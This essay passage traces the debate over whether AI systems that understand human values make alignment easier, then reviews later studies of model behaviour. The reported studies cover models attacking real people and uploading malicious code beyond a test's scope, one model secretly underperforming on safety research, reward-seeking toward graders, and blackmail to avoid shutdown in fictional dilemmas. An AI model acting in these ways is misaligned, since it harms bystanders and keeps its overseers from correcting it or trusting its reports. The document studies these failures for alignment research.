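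Another reader thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say when asked what they want or would do, while MIRI's writers often meant what people would conclude after much more thought. Anyone can get a rough version of people's stated values from GPT-4, but working out what people would conclude may take original thinking as difficult as new science.

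Soares also explained why readers might have overestimated how much specification mattered to him. When he introduced people to alignment, he usually began with how fragile values are, because that was the easiest step to follow. He privately guessed that some indirect method was the right answer, and that most of the difficulty lay in getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. Barnett's impression of the literature was therefore natural, even if it didn't match Soares's priorities.

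### Phoning a friend

Bensinger asked what anyone gained by having a program ask an AI what is good when the program could already ask a person. A comment in the same thread pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is also a very short instruction, but nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem, and phoning a moral philosopher would not solve it either.

Several people answered that a language model has advantages over a friend on the phone. The friend knows little about the decision and couldn't absorb all the relevant information in time. A superintelligence would also think much faster than the friend, so it couldn't wait for advice on everything it did. A language model built into the superintelligence could draw on the same knowledge and keep up with it.

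A model can also teach on a scale that people can't. If training another AI took a million moral judgements, a person making one a minute would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A model could finish far sooner and answer developers' new questions during the training.

One commenter thought the comparison missed a change in the order in which these systems are built. MIRI's writers had imagined a machine that would work out human values only after its designers had specified its goal. Developers can now start with a system that already has the relevant concepts and try to point to those concepts while still building it. The commenter admitted that this was hard because people understand so little of what happens inside these systems.

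These answers show that a language model could give more useful advice than a stranger on the phone, but not whether the machine would take it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, imagined developers using a model's ratings as the reward for training a more capable agent. The agent might learn to want whatever the model rates highly, whatever the model would rate highly if nobody interfered with it, or outcomes that are actually good. All three goals could produce the same behavior throughout training. If the agent later came across a harmful piece of text that the model mistakenly rates highly, only an agent that wanted good outcomes would have a reason to leave it alone.

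Barnett agreed that this was roughly the plan he had in mind for human-level AI, if researchers could also solve inner alignment. He thought it had a better than 50 per cent chance of working to his satisfaction. Kokotajlo replied that solving inner alignment, as Barnett seemed to mean it, sounded like solving the whole alignment problem.

### When machines were supposed to understand

One of Yudkowsky's critics in the thread said that everyone agreed about superintelligence and that the dispute was about what came before it. According to this critic, Yudkowsky had clearly expected AIs to lack human concepts until they were superintelligent or very nearly so. A machine would then understand people too late for anyone to use that understanding in setting its goal. If weaker machines understood people first, developers could use them while they were still safe to work with.

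The most quoted evidence is an exchange on LessWrong in 2010. A sceptic could imagine a machine that might one day understand an English sentence, but not a superintelligence that controlled the Earth's destiny. Another commenter replied that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", in the sense that Einstein was only modestly more intelligent than George W. Bush. They compared the sceptic to someone in the 1950s who thought a computer might play a legal game of chess but could never beat several grandmasters at once. Yudkowsky answered "Well said" and added that he would try to remember the line.

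The comparison came from a commenter, though Yudkowsky plainly liked it. Barnett thought it gave the critic "some support" but did not settle the matter. MIRI's defenders replied that it was a forecast of how quickly one ability would follow the other, and did not imply that teaching machines English would solve much of the alignment problem. One reader added that the commenter had expected the step to take no longer than the few decades chess had needed, so the forecast could still come true.

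Bensinger made a clearer concession, which Barnett quoted in a footnote. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it matched people in general science, and that "this is an update to some of our models of AI". Barnett guessed that this mistaken forecast was partly why specifying goals had seemed so difficult.

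Other texts make the early writers' position less clear. Bensinger quoted a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky describes programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. As it gets more intelligent, it asks whether it can inject people with heroin. The programmers refuse and add a penalty for giving people drugs. After another upgrade, it wants to alter people's brains so that they make their own opiates. By now it can roughly predict how the programmers would react, so it keeps its behavior reassuring. This AI is still under development, yet it speaks English and knows that its makers would object.

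Yudkowsky could therefore imagine a machine that understood people before it was superintelligent. The timing criticism applies much better to Bensinger's 2013 essay, where programmers have to write the seed's goal before they can ask it for help. Other writers are often unclear about when understanding would arrive, because they cared more about whether the finished machine would have the right goal.

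The defenders also doubted that better forecasts would have made Yudkowsky much more hopeful. They thought that if someone had told him in 2008 that machines would master English years before superintelligence, he would not have called a major part of the problem solved. They asked the critics to explain how language ability would help. One critic suggested making AIs reason in text that people can read. MIRI had worked on something similar, its Visible Thoughts Project.

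Yudkowsky thought that language models were a small reason for hope, because readable sentences might become essential to an AI's thinking. But he counted the success of deep learning in general as a "huge update" in the other direction, because deep learning systems are so hard to understand. He also did not want a model's predictions of what people say about morality to govern a superintelligence. He preferred to instil concepts such as corrigibility and low impact, which he believed were missing from the training data because people don't have those values in everyday life. Someone replied that people do write about these concepts, so a model can learn what they are from text.

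Another reader said Barnett was describing a change of mind shared by many people on LessWrong. In 2007 they thought that only a superintelligence could turn human values into a convenient form, and that building one for this purpose would be fatal. By 2023 a language model was doing a rough version of this without killing anyone. The reader added that this dealt with part of one item on Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal.

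### The note on the wishes essay

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his 2007 essay about the mother in the burning building. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he or MIRI had expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He argued that if he had wanted to show what AIs supposedly can't do, he would have used an AI as his example instead of a mindless device. He said the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which affected what people would have to get a superintelligence to want.

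Some readers rejected the note. One called it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI, and thought that someone who had just read the essay might know what it said better than an author remembering it after many years. Another argued that algorithmic complexity can't be neatly separated from prediction, because it is closely related to how hard something is to learn to predict.

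The essay supports Yudkowsky on the main point. It says that a safe genie must share the values behind its user's wish, and never says that a clever genie would fail to predict what the user wants. But as well as a mindless device, it discusses what could happen at "higher levels of genie intelligence", and it closes with advice about which genies are safe. Readers could reasonably apply it to AI, as Yudkowsky did in his 2011 paper.

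Barnett replied under the essay that he had never made the accusation in the note. He argued that if people had a function that reliably rated outcomes, they could connect it directly to an AI and would only need to make the AI care about that function. He thought this should be easier than making it care about everything people value.

Yudkowsky granted that a perfect function might simplify some approaches, but denied that anyone could connect it directly to an AI. He argued that a function has to exist physically somewhere, for example as a person who presses a button. An AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to take over the button. He added that even with a perfect function, nobody knew how to make an AI aim at anything in particular.

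Barnett was more optimistic that the supervisors could stay in control. He thought judging work was usually easier than producing it, and that AI tools that had no goals of their own could help developers judge it. Yudkowsky also objected to Barnett's use of the term "outer alignment" for a problem described in a 2007 essay, since other people had invented the term years later. Barnett said he was only using it as a convenient description.

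A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but said he had written the original post carelessly. His restatement relied less on what MIRI had written. He recalled that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, perhaps a formula in Python or an instruction such as "make as many paperclips as you can", and expected the AI to follow it to a disastrous extreme. He thought this worry had been misguided, at least for language models, because they generally do what their users mean.

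The restatement is easier to follow, but it relies mainly on how models act, whereas the original post cited both GPT-4's conduct and its ability to tell good outcomes from bad ones. The restatement therefore needs evidence about what models do when nobody is checking, or when an instruction conflicts with something else they have learned to pursue.

### From written goals to trained ones

Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to a general audience in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, roughly the first two-thirds tell the same basic story that appeared on mailing lists and blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008. In that story, a superintelligence will want something different from what people want, and keeping people alive will not be the most efficient way to get it.

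The conclusion is the same, but the bad goal now has a different origin. The programmers in the older examples write a goal and leave something out. In the book, developers grow an AI by training it, and it ends up with preferences that none of them chose. Yudkowsky and Soares use the familiar comparison with evolution, pointing out that people evolved a taste for sugar and then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. This version of the argument holds even if GPT-4 can describe human values perfectly, because an AI's description of good values need not match the preferences that training gave it.

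The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also gave specification a smaller role in his 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*. He divided the task into four parts:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions in situations where it could not do serious harm.
2. Make sure that it isn't merely pretending to be well behaved in those situations.
3. Learn enough about how its behavior carries over to new situations to be confident that it will also follow instructions when it could do serious harm.
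4. Give it instructions that rule out the harm.

The last part is what remains of the old problem of writing down a goal, and developers can now do it in ordinary language. Most of the difficulty is in getting from the safe situations to the dangerous ones, because developers can't test the dangerous ones freely and might not survive a mistake.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who uses neuroscience to think about future AI, doubted that language models were a good guide to the most powerful future systems. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argued that language models behave decently largely because they imitate human writing. He expected the most powerful AI to learn mainly by pursuing rewards, as animals do, with no human conduct to copy. The old worries about badly chosen rewards would then return. In a later essay, Byrnes suggested that people find such a mind hard to imagine because they have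 an inborn drive to win others' approval, which leads them to adopt other people's values. A machine would lack this drive unless somebody built it in.

If Byrnes is right, Barnett's evidence concerns a type of AI that developers will eventually replace. But language models' grasp of human values could still be useful, because developers could use the models to help design and supervise whatever comes next.

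Readers of another LessWrong essay, *Varieties of Doom*, argued over how to interpret Bostrom. Both sides can quote his *Superintelligence*, because the AI it describes may understand what its programmers meant, but only long after they have had to define its goal. Language models have made it much less certain that this understanding would come after the goal is defined.

The main texts compare as follows on the two points that people most often confused:

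| Year | Writer | Whether a machine would understand people | Whether people could state what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Yudkowsky, to Hibbard | A superintelligence could tell a tiny smiley from a human smile | Examples alone do not settle which smiles should count |
| 2007 | Yudkowsky, on wishes | The main example is a device with no mind | No wish shorter than a whole morality is safe |
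| 2008 | Yudkowsky, *Ghosts in the Machine* | It will not see what seems obvious to its programmers unless they know how to make it see | There is no ghost to correct a program that fails to say what its authors meant |
| 2010 | A LessWrong commenter, with Yudkowsky's approval | Understanding English is only modestly easier than controlling Earth's destiny | Not discussed |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Helm | Their genie "recognizes only precise specifications" | The moral theories they test all lead to disaster |
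| 2013 | Bensinger, on the genie | A superintelligence would, but the seed might not | Programmers must do it before the machine can help |
| 2014 | Bostrom | The finished AI may know what its makers meant | Direct definitions fail, and indirect methods look more promising |
| 2016 | Soares, on value learning | It could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them | Extracting preferences from a model of a person is hard |
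| 2016 | Yudkowsky, in a talk | An AI still under development speaks English and foresees objections | Each correction to the goal leaves another loophole |
| 2017 | Soares, in a talk | Not the point of the cauldron example | Even a simple task goes wrong if the goal leaves too much out |
| 2023 | Barnett | MIRI always expected a superintelligence to do so | MIRI thought it would be hard, and GPT-4 comes close to doing it |
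| 2023 | Bensinger, in reply | Language ability came earlier than he and Yudkowsky had predicted | MIRI never saw a function like Barnett's as an important part of the problem |
| 2024 | Yudkowsky, in his note | He never said that a superintelligence would fail to | The complexity of values matters for what a machine has to want |

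## What language models show about knowing and following intent, 2022 to 2026

Barnett relied partly on how reliably GPT-4 did what its users meant. Models had not learned to do this just by growing larger. GPT-3 was trained only to continue text. If someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might add a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Its training data included plenty about the moon landing, but it had not been trained to fulfil requests.

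OpenAI used human ratings to change this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the resulting InstructGPT models. People first wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. People then compared answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict which answers they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

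The smaller model had almost certainly absorbed less about the world and about people, so greater knowledge can't explain the preference. This supports the view, shared by Bensinger and Soares, that understanding people differs from acting on that understanding. But it also shows that for everyday requests, developers could get a model to act on what it understood with fairly few resources. OpenAI did not have to define a good answer first, although Muehlhauser and Helm's insistence on explicit goals would suggest that this was necessary.

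Among the early designs, InstructGPT most resembles Hibbard's from 2004, but it uses a network that predicts ratings where Hibbard proposed a recogniser of happiness. Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard therefore applies to InstructGPT too, because its training rewards answers that raters would approve of, which may differ from answers that serve the user. InstructGPT could do little more than write text, so its success is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act when the two differ.

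### Attacks on people outside the exercise

By 2026 developers were giving models tools and tasks that took many hours. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately made the conditions permissive, with the open internet available and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating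 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

The model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the testers had invented them. If it was simply mistaken, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. On long tasks the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

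The added evidence changed the model's answers. After about four edits, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Muehlhauser and Helm's formula predicts this pattern for a machine whose goal gives no weight to bystanders, because new evidence about people changes its predictions but not its goal. This may be the closest result from a trained model to Bensinger's genie. But the other 22 runs don't fit, because a machine that cared only about the protected data would have treated the explicit prohibition as one more fact about its makers' wishes. Mythos 5 usually obeyed it, though it gave very little weight to harm that it could have worked out for itself.

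It is also unclear how much the model "knew" while it was attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues read its reasoning and that of other models that attacked in the same replays. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacks included explicit thought about real-world harm. In many cases, then, the judgement a model gave when asked may have played no part in its decision. The researchers suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over well to answering direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks.

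When Mythos 5 did think about the maintainer, it often reasoned badly. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes would presumably have gone both ways.

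This weakens Loosemore's argument that a machine unable to grasp people's plain objections would be just as confused about other things. Mythos 5 reasoned poorly about a question whose honest answer would have ended its attack, but competently enough about the attack. It is far from superintelligent, and a more capable machine might not make such a convenient mistake. One of MIRI's defenders had told Barnett that reality corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad preferences, but this false belief went uncorrected because it didn't hinder the task.

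Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Three failures in similar tests

Anthropic has also assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because somebody had misconfigured the test. They also left out the condition that mattered, which was what systems the model was allowed to attack. A human contractor would probably have inferred that limit. Yudkowsky had argued that every wish leaves out most of what the wisher cares about, and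 Bensinger had warned in 2013 that a machine might understand a request and still give too little weight to the unspoken part.

The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. This was mainly a mistake about what the testers wanted. When researchers reran the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

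Mythos 5 was harder to correct. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In reruns, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding work, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so less well when it was trying to finish the task.

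An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but it kept attacking in most reruns from points in the same episode. The stop is therefore weak evidence that the model was acting on what it had learned about its makers' wishes.

Anthropic first explained the incidents as honest mistakes, because the models had said repeatedly that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and described the behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness, but it found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. The incidents therefore offer some support for the old warning that a machine might pursue a task without regard to what its makers left unsaid, but none for Bostrom's picture of a machine that hides its real goal until it is strong enough to act.

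Newer models did better in simulated tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models. OpenAI built a similar test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did.

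These improvements support Karnofsky and Goertzel's expectation that people would learn from the failures of early systems and build better ones. But a model may score well because it behaves better or because it has become better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to be very informative. They also thought that Claude Opus 5.5's greater suspicion of being tested might partly explain why it did not attack.

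### Working less hard without saying so

GPT-6 Astra had a different fault. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI compared the model's work on matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the stated purpose was to make AI more capable, but only about 10 per cent when it was safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing less. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

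Because the tasks were matched, a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop. OpenAI found that it coincided with ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved tasks such as teaching models to escape monitoring. The model seems to have understood the request and held back because of something else it had learned, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm's pleasure maximiser carries out a badly written goal too thoroughly. This supports Soares's claim that a machine can understand an intention without acting on it, and Wang's expectation that a learning system would acquire motives its designers had not chosen. The support is modest, because the difference was six percentage points and OpenAI did not find its exact cause.

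In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that would do the right thing even when its programmers were wrong, and a model with moral doubts about its instructions is a step in that direction. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The problem was the concealment, which Soares and his colleagues had ruled out in their definition of a corrigible machine. Developers can discuss an open refusal and decide whether to change the model, but they can't correct a fault that looks like an ordinary lack of ability.

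### Following the grader

Dewey's cleaning robot was a reward maximizer by definition. It is hard to find out whether training with rewards produces anything like it. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards the intended behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what different people and systems wanted. One copy might learn that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership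 wants honesty. Another would learn the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies do the same thing:

Gap = R(grader wants A, leadership wants B) − R(grader wants B, leadership wants A)

Here R is the rate at which a copy does A. The opposing preferences matter because a model told only what the grader prefers may assume that everyone else agrees. It could then follow the grader's taste in order to please its users. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it usually identified which one each model was trained to please.

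In the main honesty test, the model promises a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then has to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. A version from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. An early version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, a gap of 16 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

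The researchers also ran tests with trivial preferences, such as whether the grader liked single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of users, leadership and a fictional European law changed little. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

The results support Dewey's warning in a limited form. More training with rewards made the model's behavior depend more on what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed its developers wanted the opposite. The results also fit Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard that a system can behave well during training for a reason that will not last, since the late version of o3 was quite honest as long as it thought honesty earned the reward.

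But depending on the grader is far from seizing control of it, as Dewey's robot does when it takes the button. Højmark and colleagues did see some versions of o3 open the grading program, but to find out what it checked rather than to take it over. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. OpenAI never released these versions, which had not had the safety training that might have changed their behavior.

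The trend is particularly relevant to Byrnes's prediction about machines that learn mainly from rewards instead of by imitating people. In the o3 run, a model that had first learned by imitating text received more and more training with rewards, and it moved in the direction he expected.

### Lessons that carry over to new situations

Some evidence also suggests that developers can teach a model something broader than how to pass a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, a model with access to a company's email would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. One such model, with the goal of serving American interests, reasoned that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". Omohundro had attributed the same thought to his chess robot in 2008.

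Claude 4 probably misbehaved because nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations. When it had to act as an agent, it seems to have treated the scene as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, but a robot protecting a fixed goal would have no reason to act differently under another name. The model may have learned its argument from people who wrote about machines like the ones Omohundro described, so its reasoning supports him less than it appears to.

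Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and behaved well. This reduced the rate of bad choices only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

A different kind of training material did equally well with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, a person asks for advice about an ethical problem and the model gives a careful answer. The model only gives advice and faces no dilemma of its own, yet training on the examples improved its behaviour when it later had to act. It also scored better on a broader audit than the models trained on near-copies of the test. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used stories about admirable AIs and documents about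 Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning.

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that giving a machine the reasons behind people's choices would work better than giving it a list of the choices, and these experiments support him. They also give some support to Goertzel and Wang, who thought a machine could learn morality through something like an education. *Complexity of value*, however, had suggested that a machine might learn to act well in three kinds of situation and still fail in a fourth. Training on near-copies of the test did have that weakness, but training on the advice and the stories generalized much further.

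Examples alone may still not determine a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about different sets of principles, then the same alignment training, and found that the models could end up with different values depending on the documents. Yudkowsky had made the same point about smiles and regarded it as an obstacle, because a learner might favour different concepts from its teachers. Li and colleagues used ordinary prose to influence which concepts their models favoured.

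Anthropic's researchers differ in emphasis on how widely such training generalises. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affected it only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most direct training generalised badly and warned that their better methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. Anthropic had applied those methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 up to May 2026. Mythos 5 came later and presumably had similar training, but it still attacked strangers when a task became difficult.

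Developers now write down what they want from a model in ordinary language. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, the models should serve what people value, and an instruction is usually the best guide to that. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who asks for box A because he wants the diamond, although the Model Spec gives more weight to the request itself. Bostrom's programmers had to define happiness in mathematical operators and memory addresses, and in that respect stating a goal has become far easier. But the Model Spec describes how OpenAI hopes its models will behave, and six days after the reorganisation OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra's hidden lack of effort.

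### Why these models are an imperfect test of a seed AI

Language models learn about people before anyone trains them to behave in a particular way, which reverses the order the Institute's writers feared. A seed AI that learned mainly by experimenting on its own design might not understand honesty or good advice when its makers needed to refer to them. Success with language models is therefore weak evidence about such a machine, but good evidence that developers have another way to build capable AI.

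Models can also copy conduct from human writing. A model that gives kind advice may be imitating kind advisers, and one that resorts to blackmail may be imitating a villain. Neither case reveals much about what a machine would do if it had a stable goal and worked out for itself how to achieve it.

Developers could also retrain or withdraw every model in these studies. Yudkowsky predicted that a machine too weak to resist its makers would behave well whatever its goals, so good behavior from such models can't refute him. The attacks by Mythos 5 are also poor evidence for his view, because a machine behaving well only until it could resist its makers would be unlikely to attack strangers during a test and write out its reasoning where the testers could read it.

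Models already help shape the values of other models, which is perhaps the closest these experiments come to self-improvement. In the work on ethical advice, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote its draft answers to fit the constitution more closely, and researchers then trained the model on the results. The rate of bad choices was about 1 per cent with the rewriting and 19 per cent without it. Bensinger had said that programmers could not get a superintelligence's help with the seed it would grow from. Here a much weaker system helped correct its own values, but people chose the principles, measured the outcome and could start again if it was bad. A seed AI would go through many rounds of change, perhaps with nobody checking them.

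Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies. Mythos 5 had a serious inconsistency, because it condemned an attack when asked about it but carried it out when it had a task to finish. If a system like that made itself consistent, it might give up such attacks, or it might stop condemning them. The replays can't show which, because the model in them had no way to change itself.
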